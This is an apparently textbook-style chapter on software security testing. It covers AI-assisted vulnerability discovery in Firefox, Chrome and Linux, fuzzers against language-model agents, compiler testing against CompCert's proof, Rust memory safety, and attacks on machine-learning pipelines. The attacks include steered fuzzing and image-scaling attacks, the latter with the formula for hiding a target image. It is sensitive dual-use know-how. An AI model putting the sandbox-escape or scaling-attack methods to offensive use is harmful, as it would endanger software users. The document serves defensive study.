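Mozilla generally doesn't try to find out whether an attacker could exploit a bug. It gives a high severity rating to certain kinds of memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, and assumes that any of them could be exploited with enough effort. Some of the 271 vulnerabilities may therefore be bugs that nobody could exploit. Mozilla accepts this because testing each one would take time away from finding and fixing others, and because testers could wrongly judge a dangerous bug harmless. Dullien's observation that experts have repeatedly been wrong to call bugs harmless supports this policy.

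Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the vulnerabilities that the company had sent to Mozilla. It asked the model to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target computer. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, the model succeeded with two of the vulnerabilities. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections.

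Anthropic predicted in the same post that the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them would not last long, and it narrowed within months. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used AI agents to build a complete compromise of Chrome in six days in August 2026. Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, the same job would have taken a team of four six to nine months. XBOW has an interest in making its product look fast, but Google confirmed the compromise by paying a $250,000 reward. The sandbox still made the attack harder, because the exploit had to combine three bugs in different parts of the browser.

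OpenAI tested a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 1,724 known bugs in the Linux kernel. The model wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while an earlier OpenAI model with the same research tools wrote them for 166, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

### What the model could not get past

When Mozilla searched for sandbox escapes, it let the model assume that the attacker already controlled the sandboxed process. The model could rewrite Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code ran only in that process, and then had to make something go wrong in the parent process. This attacker is deliberately strong, like Dullien's bit-flipper. The model found several escapes. A Google agent using the company's Gemini model found a sandbox escape in Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes it as a flaw more than 13 years old that would have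 let a compromised website process trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

One route out of Firefox's sandbox, known as prototype pollution, stayed closed because of an earlier change by Mozilla. In JavaScript, many objects share a common parent object, called a prototype. If an object lacks a property that a program requests, JavaScript looks for it in the prototype. An attacker who can change a prototype can therefore change the behaviour of all the objects that depend on it, including objects in code that the attacker can't access directly. Security researchers had used this trick in several escapes that went through JavaScript in Firefox's parent process. Mozilla froze the prototypes there by default, so that code can no longer alter them, rather than repairing each case separately.

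The pipeline's logs contained many attempts to escape by this route, and the frozen prototypes stopped them. Freezing the prototypes removed a step that a whole family of exploits needed, including exploits nobody had written yet, whereas an ordinary repair removes only one bug. The failed attempts are stronger evidence than a week of fuzzing without a crash, because they targeted this defence specifically, but they do not prove that there is no way around it.

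The model had more success against RLBox, a small sandbox within a process. Firefox runs some third-party libraries in RLBox and checks the values that come out. The model found a gap in these checks and used it to escape.

### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

Mozilla's figures can't show how language models compare with fuzzers, because Mozilla put far more new effort into the models. Groß made a more direct comparison at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, using V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The fuzzer Fuzzilli and the language model agent Big Sleep both check new V8 code automatically. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep reviews the latest changes once a day and writes test cases for any bugs it suspects. Both send their findings to the same system, which files the bug reports.

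Which of them looks better from April to September 2026 depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The first row favours Big Sleep partly because Big Sleep reported many faults in V8's configuration, which were real but had little effect on security. The second row favours Fuzzilli because that row still includes duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. The system that files the reports may record several crashes from one bug as separate bugs. Groß cites a Fuzzilli report that the system filed and closed on the same day without any developer acting on it. Most likely, a developer had fixed a bug filed separately with a slightly different crash record, and the fix stopped both crashes.

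Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if a developer had made at least one fix for it and its report was neither a duplicate nor a misunderstanding of intended behaviour. This cut Fuzzilli's total by almost four-fifths and Big Sleep's by about half. Groß calls the result roughly a tie. The comparison does not measure cost, since neither system was set up to find bugs as cheaply as possible, and it covers only one program, for which Google had a specialised fuzzer.

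In the bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs overlapped between the two methods, but this way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap. Project Zero also tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both methods could find in principle, and estimated the overlap at about 60%. By either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both.

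The difference between 25% and 60% matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how many bugs are left. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose that one search finds $n_1$ bugs, a second finds $n_2$, and $m$ bugs are in both groups. The second search has found a share $m/n_1$ of the first group. If it has found the same share of all the bugs there are, their total number is about

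$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Groß's percentages come from different sets of bugs, so they can't be used directly in this formula, but a hypothetical example shows how much the overlap affects the estimate. If two searches each find 40 bugs and 10 of them are the same, the estimated total is 160, which leaves 90 undiscovered. If 24 are the same, the estimated total is about 67, which leaves about 11.

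The formula also assumes that bugs one method finds easily are no easier or harder than average for the other to find. Fuzzers and language models seem to be good at finding somewhat different bugs, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The estimate also omits bugs that neither method could ever find, which would make it too low.

### Are the defects finite?

When Firefox 150 came out, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively". (A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers.) The post concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would at last be able to find them all.

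Mozilla argues that language models could remove attackers' advantage over defenders. Attackers need only one bug and can spend months of skilled work looking for it, which is worthwhile as long as people can find bugs that the defenders' machines miss. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If machines can cheaply find whatever an expert could, the attackers' months of work no longer give them an advantage. Mozilla also hadn't seen the model find a bug that was beyond the best human researchers. It doesn't expect future models to discover incomprehensible new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate modules so that they could reason about it.

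The part about cost is convincing, but the observations behind it cover only bugs that people or models have found. A bug that both people and current models overlook would not appear in Mozilla's comparison. The claim that the defects are finite is close to a truism, since a program has a finite amount of code. It is interesting only if searches can find all the defects and developers can remove them faster than they add new ones.

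Language models had not found every vulnerability in Firefox by the end of 2026. Two weeks after the first post, Mozilla wrote that it had not "bottomed on all the latent bugs" and that its scans were still largely confined to selected files and functions. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using language models to find and fix security bugs, and that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had helped find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). All 81 were of high severity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview had missed some of them, unless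 developers had introduced all 81 since April.

New code is the more lasting difficulty. Suppose that developers add $a$ bugs a month and that searches find and remove a fraction $f$ of the bugs present. The number of bugs stops falling when removals equal additions, which happens at

$$B = \frac{a}{f}.$$

If developers add 20 bugs a month and searches remove a tenth of those present each month, the number of bugs settles at 200, or at 40 if searches remove half. Better models can make this number small, but it doesn't reach zero while people keep changing the program. This estimate is optimistic because it treats all bugs as equally easy to find, whereas Böhme and Falk found that each further bug takes a fuzzer much more work than the last.

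In V8, Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, which check newly added code, found dozens of actionable vulnerabilities in six months, which gives some idea of $a$. Mozilla plans to have models check each change to Firefox as developers add it, which would catch some bugs before they reach users. In a footnote to its first post, Mozilla also acknowledges that AI-written code could grow beyond what people can understand, and that bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

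### The flood of disclosures

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed across all software in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 in all of 2025. Anthropic's programme accounted for few of these, with 442 entries credited to it by the security firm VulnCheck.

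These totals fit Mozilla's claim and the opposite view about equally well. Disclosures would rise sharply if AI were quickly exhausting a limited stock of old bugs, but also if the stock were much larger than anyone had thought. A long decline after the peak would be more informative. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

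CVE counts are also a poor way to follow the trend. Firefox 159, released in October, had 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is four times the 41 entries for Firefox 150, but those 41 entries covered more than 300 bugs. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally, and has shortened the time between releases. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to bugs they discover themselves.

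Known attacks have grown more slowly than disclosures. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It added 324 by 27 November 2026, 45% more than the 224 it added in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The catalogue can include only attacks that somebody has noticed.

A bug fix protects users only once it is installed on their computers, and rushed fixes can cause damage. In mid-November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, Apple, several large American banks, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the failures at the banks and the NSA to badly installed patches. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws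 that Mythos had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit unpatched flaws. Steinhauer expects the work to follow a bell curve, slowing once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

Patching may not explain all of these failures. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US government saw "zero" indication of an attack or of a link between the failures, and that Microsoft partly blamed a server upgrade.

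## Random testing of a formally verified compiler

Fuzzers and language models find bugs, but nobody knows how many they miss. Where formal verification works, it avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared such a proof with ordinary testing by running random programs through many ordinary compilers and through CompCert, which comes with a proof of correctness.

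A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster without changing what it does. A mistake in the translation can put a bug into a program whose source code is correct. The version of the compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated a small function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255, and neither the compiler nor the translated function crashed.

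### Comparing compilers with one another

To catch such an error, a tester needs an oracle, a way to recognise a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues used differential testing, in which they generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith and compiled each one with several compilers. Each compiled version printed a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. If two versions printed the same number and a third printed a different one, the third compiler was probably at fault.

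This oracle can't detect a mistake that all the compilers share. The team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. It suggests this is because most compiler bugs are in code that works on an internal form of the program, and that form differs a lot between compilers. Shared errors may be more common in other kinds of software. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson found a substantial number of them among separately written versions of one program.

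The comparison also requires a program with a single correct result, which many C programs don't have. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, after which the compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated, the compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers could therefore disagree about a carelessly generated program. To avoid this, Csmith analyses each piece of code as it generates the program, drops unsafe pieces, and adds run-time checks around risky arithmetic.

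Undefined behaviour can also create security holes. Developers of Native Client, a Google sandbox, accidentally introduced an undefined operation while reorganising some code. Because of it, the compiler removed one of the sandbox's safety checks.

### More than 325 bugs

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a new release until the bug is fixed. On at least eight occasions, someone else later reported a mistranslation the team had already found, so at least some of the bugs mattered in practice.

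The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimisation is allowed. For example, LLVM shortens "$x = a$ or $x < b$" to "$x < b$" when $a$ and $b$ are constants and $a < b$. This is correct because any $x$ equal to $a$ is also less than $b$. But one version of LLVM compared the constants as if neither could be negative, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293. It therefore treated 0 as less than −3 and shortened "$x = 0$ or $x < -3$" to "$x < -3$", which gives the wrong answer when $x$ is 0.

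Code coverage was a poor indicator of these bugs, as it was of the division by zero in GitHub's web server example. GCC's own test suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that to only 75.58%.

LLVM still had plenty of bugs fifteen years later. Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over compiler code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, many of them mistranslations.

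### CompCert's theorem

CompCert compiles a large subset of C. Its developers proved that its optimisations preserve a program's meaning, and the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) checked each step of the proof. A faulty safety check like LLVM's would have left a gap in the proof, and Coq would have rejected it.

As *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) explains, the theorem has two conditions. If $S$ is a C program and $A$ is the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, then

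$$\text{compile}(S) = A \ \text{ and }\ S \text{ runs without undefined behaviour} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{behaviour}(A) = \text{behaviour}(S).$$

"Behaviour" here means what an outside observer can see, such as the program's output. The theorem covers every program that meets its conditions.

Under these conditions, CompCert may crash or fail to translate a program without violating the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover runs with undefined behaviour, such as the forbidden memory reads in Heartbleed. If a program contains a mistake whose behaviour C defines, such as granting access to the wrong user, CompCert will preserve the mistake.

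The proof also depends on a trusted computing base, the parts of a system that have to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides these parts into formal models of things such as the processor, components with no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists examples for CompCert, including the logic behind Coq, the software that turns CompCert's Coq code into a runnable program, the formal definition of C, and some unproved code at the beginning and end of the translation.

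### Where CompCert's errors were

Csmith found six similar bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the C source and which the proof did not cover. In one of them, CompCert 1.6 mistranslated a comparison of −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1. −1 is always smaller, but the translated program gave the opposite answer.

Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves memory for a function and stores the amount in a 16-bit field, but the model left out that limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with −44,432 in a field that goes down only to −32,768. The proof was correct, but only for the processor as modeled. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm. The team also found a handful of crashes, which the theorem allows.

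Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith found no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. For comparison, testing 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, each at five optimisation levels, on a million random programs took a week and a half on 20 four-core machines, or about 2.3 years on one core.

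Six years of testing without an error would be limited evidence by itself, because Csmith can't generate programs that use strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, among other things. The location of the earlier errors is more informative. Every other compiler the team tested had bugs in its optimiser, but they found none in CompCert's, which its developers had proved correct.

CompCert's proof took a lot of work, and in 2011 the compiler still lacked some useful features of C. Few developers of mainstream compilers had the skills to prove a new optimisation correct. Such work is easiest to justify where failures would have severe consequences. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert for software in nuclear safety systems. The developers of these systems strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

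### Memory-safe languages

Most programmers will never write a proof in Coq, but a memory-safe language gives them a weaker guarantee for almost no extra effort. It guarantees only that no part of a program reads or writes memory it should not be using. Rust enforces this partly when the program compiles, by tracking which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejecting code that might use memory after its release. It also checks array positions while the program runs, and stops the program if one is out of range. A Rust version of Heartbleed's mistake would most likely have stopped the server instead of leaking its memory.

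The guarantee does not require the program to be correct. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) lists three properties that Rust's compiler does not guarantee: that the program gives correct answers, that it cannot halt with an error, and that the sections programmers mark "unsafe" handle memory correctly. Kani is a tool that proves such properties using small test-like programs, and Rust's developers use it to verify more than 16,000 of these programs each time someone changes the standard library.

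Google's figures for Android suggest that the weaker guarantee is worth having. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share for that year was below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of vulnerability became more common.

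The Hacker News (2025) quotes Vander Stoep as saying that Android's Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for its size than its C and C++ code. Some of that difference may come from the age and purpose of the code, since Google did not assign the languages at random, but the difference is so large that these effects probably don't explain all of it.

### A search for broken rules

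As memory errors become rarer, logic bugs make up a larger share of the remaining bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as cases where software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause a crash, and differential testing helps only if another program does the same job.

Anthropic tested four ways of using its model Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 such bugs in the database SQLite and three compression and image libraries. Developers had already fixed all 21. According to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers ran each input that the model submitted on the program before and after the fix, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. This is differential testing with the fixed program as the second version, so it works only for bugs that someone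 has already fixed.

In *agentic code review*, the model read the code and tested its suspicions. For *informal correctness proofs*, it tried to argue that the code always obeyed a rule, and looked for a bug wherever the argument failed. *Symbolic execution* treats a program's inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to find values that lead to a given path. The fourth method was *fuzzing*, with checks that the model wrote. Each method had three attempts at every bug, both with and without a statement of the broken rule:

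| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The 13 in the third row overstates symbolic execution's contribution. The model found those bugs by reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

Much of the difficulty seems to have been working out what the program was supposed to do, since the proof method found every bug once the model had the rule. The poor result for fuzzing does not apply to software in general, because the benchmark contained only logic bugs. The set was also small, and Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that newer models have memorized some of the old bugs. This makes it harder to interpret the improvement in code review without the rule, from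 one bug found by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 found by Claude Mythos 5.2.

Recall of old bugs can't explain the new ones that Anthropic found. Claude found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs with full system privileges. Any user of the computer could have used it to change who owned system files and take complete control. Antipov writes that new hardware protections for memory would not have stopped this. A memory-safe language would not necessarily have helped either, since changing a file's owner is not a memory error. Apple has fixed the flaw.

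### When the checker is wrong

Anthropic's other findings were in software and hardware that people rely on to check something else. Caliptra is an open-source security module for chips that verifies firmware, the low-level software a device starts with. An attacker could have swapped the firmware after Caliptra checked it but before the chip loaded it. Even a correct check would then have given no protection, because the chip would have run different firmware. Caliptra's developers have fixed this.

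The Linux kernel lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, that run inside the kernel. Before a program runs, a verifier examines it and should reject it if it could access memory improperly. Claude tried to prove that the verifier was sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe program, and found more than 100 violations. One had existed since 2020 and let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. This bug arose because the verifier applied a rule about 64-bit memory addresses to a comparison of only 32 bits. An address that isn't zero can still have zeros in all of its lower 32 bits, so the rule did not hold.

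Claude also found several dozen cases in which Rust's compiler accepted programs that broke the language's safety guarantee. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program, with no "unsafe" sections, that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler had accepted such code since April 2019, and the bug was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar issues.

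Android's gains in memory safety hold despite these discoveries. The Rust bug existed for nearly the whole time that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities were falling, and the density of these vulnerabilities in Rust code was still a thousand times lower. Programmers trying to write correct code seldom write the odd combinations that expose a compiler's mistakes. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense.

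The eBPF verifier is more exposed because an attacker may write the program it checks, so even a very rare error matters. The same would be true of Rust's compiler if someone relied on it to make a stranger's code safe to run.

One remedy is to keep the trusted part small. CompCert's proof is long, but a small program inside Coq checks it, and an error elsewhere in Coq should not let a false proof through. Another is to prove properties of the compiled code directly, so that a compiler error can't invalidate the result. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the proofs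 depends on the proof checker, the processor model, and the much shorter statements of what Claude proved.

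## Software bugs in machine-learning programs

Before a face-finding program can run its learned model, it has to open an image file, decompress it, resize the picture and store the pixels as a table of numbers. Ordinary software does this work, and an input that makes it fail can change the program's answer without exploiting a flaw in the model. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) searched for such inputs to widely used machine-learning programs. The models in those programs were simpler than neural networks, but neural networks depend on the same kind of surrounding code.

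### Where untrusted data enters

The attacker in this threat model has the program's source code and controls some of its inputs, but can't stop other people from supplying inputs too. The attacker would rather have the program keep running and give wrong answers unnoticed than take over the computer, which is the aim of most exploits.

Stevens and colleagues divided a typical machine-learning program into parts and listed what could go wrong in each:

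| Part of the program | Likely faults | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction (turning a file into numbers) | Missing checks on the input | Wrong answers, crashes, control of the machine |
| Prediction | Numbers too large or too small to store, NaN, lost precision | Wrong answers |
| Loss function and training loop | The same | A badly trained model, or training that never ends |
| Stored model | Lost precision | Wrong answers |
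| Clustering (sorting samples into groups) | The same as for prediction | Samples in the wrong group |

A computer stores NaN, short for "not a number", as the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so a single NaN can spread through a whole computation.

Only feature extraction receives data directly from outside. An attacker can reach the other parts through it if it passes on corrupted values or if a memory error in it overwrites their data. Attackers can also use trained models, which people often download from strangers. A program has to parse a model file like any other input, and some formats can contain code that runs when the program loads the file.

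### Steered fuzzing

The fuzzer AFL reports inputs that crash a program, but a face detector doesn't crash when it misses a face. Stevens and colleagues therefore changed the program instead of AFL, a method they call *steered fuzzing*. First they made the program exit normally whenever decoding an image caused a memory error, so that AFL wouldn't report those errors. Then they added a deliberate crash at the point where the program has found no face in a picture. They gave AFL a photograph in which the detector found a face, and AFL could then report any altered version in which the detector found none.

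After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzing tool AFL produced an image file that OpenCV, a popular computer-vision library, decoded into a garbled picture in which the detector found no face. Google Photos displayed the same file correctly, with the face visible. The method produced such files in all five trials.

The deliberate crash doesn't show whether the cause was a decoding bug, a mistake by the detector, or a photograph so damaged that nobody could find a face in it. A person has to look at the results or compare them with another program's, as the team did with Google Photos.

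The team found seven bugs and could exploit all but one. Three were in OpenCV and two in Malheur, a tool that sorts malware into families. One was in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files, and one was in the Python library scikit-learn. They found the scikit-learn bug by reading the code, because AFL didn't work with Python.

They disclosed five vulnerabilities, three of which received new CVE numbers. Two of the three were memory errors in OpenCV, and the third was the libarchive bug, which could let an attacker run any code. That bug affected far more than machine learning because Linux and Apple's OS X both included the library. Bugs that only led to wrong answers got no CVE numbers, and developers said they would not fix many of them.

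A simple filter stops most of the files that crash OpenCV. It first opens each image with a second library and rejects any that fail to load. Only 7 of 3,197 crashing images (0.22%) got through. The garbled photograph also got through, because it is a valid JPEG file.

### Are implementation bugs more powerful?

Stevens and colleagues argue that bugs in an implementation enable "strictly more powerful attacks" than misleading a correct algorithm does. Their best evidence is Malheur, where a corrupted archive could make the program write outside the proper block of memory and into the table that holds every sample's features. The attacker could then change the data of other people's samples, which an adversarial example can't do. The attack requires only one file and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. An attacker who used the libarchive bug to gain control of the machine could make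 the program give any answer.

"Strictly more powerful" is accurate for a bug that gives control of the machine, but not for all seven bugs. The scikit-learn bug loses precision only when the input numbers are very large. Malheur also loses precision when it rounds numbers, but steered fuzzing found no case where this moved a sample to another group. The attack on Malheur's table worked with the random placement of data in memory switched off, so a real attacker would probably need a second bug to get past that protection. Stevens and colleagues also list success on the first attempt as an advantage of their attacks, but this leaves out the 10.1 million attempts AFL had already made on a local copy.

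The attacker also needs a bug to exist. The attack on the table stopped working after developers patched libarchive and Malheur in the spring of 2016. No such patch removes adversarial examples, which exploit what the model has learned. Implementation bugs can give an attacker more power than adversarial examples do, but they are much easier to fix.

### A sheep that shrinks to a wolf

Most image networks accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the software shrinks larger ones first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a picture that looks like a sheep at full size but like a wolf once shrunk. A classifier labelled it "White Wolf", which was correct for the picture it received. Baidu's commercial service labelled a similar picture as a grey wolf with 94% confidence. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Tencent and Aliyun,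 although the team had to infer how each one resized its images.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the cause to the way programs shrink pictures. To reduce a row of $n$ pixels to $n'$, a program moves along the row in steps of

$$\beta = \frac{n}{n'}$$

pixels, and at each stop it takes a weighted average of the pixels inside a small window. Several common methods keep the window the same width however large the step is. If the step is wider than the window, the pixels between one window and the next have no effect on the result. In one of their examples, nine pixels become two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. Anyone who controls those three pixels controls the result, whatever the other six show.

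The effect is stronger in two dimensions. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel at each stop and so uses only $1/\beta^2$ of the pixels. If a picture 1,120 pixels square is shrunk to 224 pixels square, then $\beta = 5$ and only 4% of the pixels affect the result. An attacker can put the wolf in those pixels and leave the rest of the sheep picture unchanged.

To make the change as hard to notice as possible, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the source picture $S$ that makes the shrunken version match a target picture $T$:

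$$\min \|\Delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T| \le \tau \ \text{ at every pixel},$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The network appears nowhere in this problem. The attack would therefore work just as well against a network that resisted every adversarial example. It can also hide tampering with training data, because, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the changes become visible only after downscaling.

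Xiao and colleagues say that they exploited a weakness in the scaling algorithms, not in the code that implements them. The resizing code works as specified. The fault is in the system as a whole, because its developers assumed that a shrunken picture shows the same thing as the original. This is generally true of ordinary photographs, but not of pictures designed to violate that assumption.

Repairing this flaw is much easier than making a network robust, because resizing is simple arithmetic that people can analyse completely. Quiring and colleagues built a defence that cleans only the pixels the scaling method will use. They report that it prevents every variant of the attack, and it held up in tests against attackers who knew about it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found a simpler remedy in antialiasing, an option that smooths a picture as it shrinks. Switching it on stopped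 the attack studied there but reduced performance by a couple of percent. TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, a member of Quiring's team, as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

### Coverage for neural networks

Fuzzing a network's own behaviour needs a different measure of coverage, because a network runs nearly the same code for every picture. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code for each of the 15 networks they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a layer, and its output is a single number. It counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold $t$. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, *neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one input activates:

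$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

The ten inputs that ran all of the code never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons.

For an oracle, DeepXplore uses differential testing, as Csmith did for compilers, with three networks that do the same job. It starts from an input $x$ to which all three give the same label $c$. It then picks one network $j$ and one neuron $n$ that no input has activated yet, and follows the gradient to increase

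$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)_c$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output. The first term keeps the other networks on the original label, the second pushes network $j$ away from it, and the third pushes the neuron toward activation. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms.

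Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that might occur in real life, such as making the whole picture darker or covering part of it. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, towards the guard rail, when the same picture was made slightly darker. From 2,000 photographs of everyday objects, DeepXplore produced at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three well-known classifiers.

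As with compilers, the method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Shared mistakes may be more common among neural networks, because the networks for a task generally learn from the same data. DeepXplore also has trouble finding disagreements between networks that are almost identical. When the training data for two networks differed by only one example in 60,000, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

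Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, objected that neuron coverage reaches its maximum too quickly. Earlier work had shown that 25 random pictures of handwritten digits activate nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier. TensorFuzz instead treats the outputs of a group of neurons as a point, and keeps an input if its point is farther than a set distance from the points of all earlier inputs. Otherwise it works much like AFL, changing inputs at random and adding the ones it keeps to a queue.

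TensorFuzz was good at finding numerical errors. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe version of the loss $-\log p$. If $p$ rounds down to zero, the loss is infinite, and further arithmetic on it can give NaN. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no picture in its dataset caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that caused one in all ten of its runs, while random changes without coverage guidance found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients would have helped little, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

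The experiment used a planted bug, so it doesn't show how common such bugs are. *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, reports that the tool also found broken loss functions in popular GitHub projects.

Another test compared a classifier with a copy that stored each number in 16 bits instead of 32, as developers often do to save memory and time. The two agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. TensorFuzz then searched for altered pictures on which they disagreed, and found one for 70% of the pictures it tried. The alterations could be large, up to 0.4 per pixel, or 40% of the range from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

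### Does neuron coverage predict failures?

The original evidence that coverage helped DeepXplore was weak. In three runs on handwritten digits, making coverage a goal raised coverage by only one or two percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell each time, in one case from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argued that the disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity by how far the altered pictures were from the originals, which does not show that the failures had different causes.

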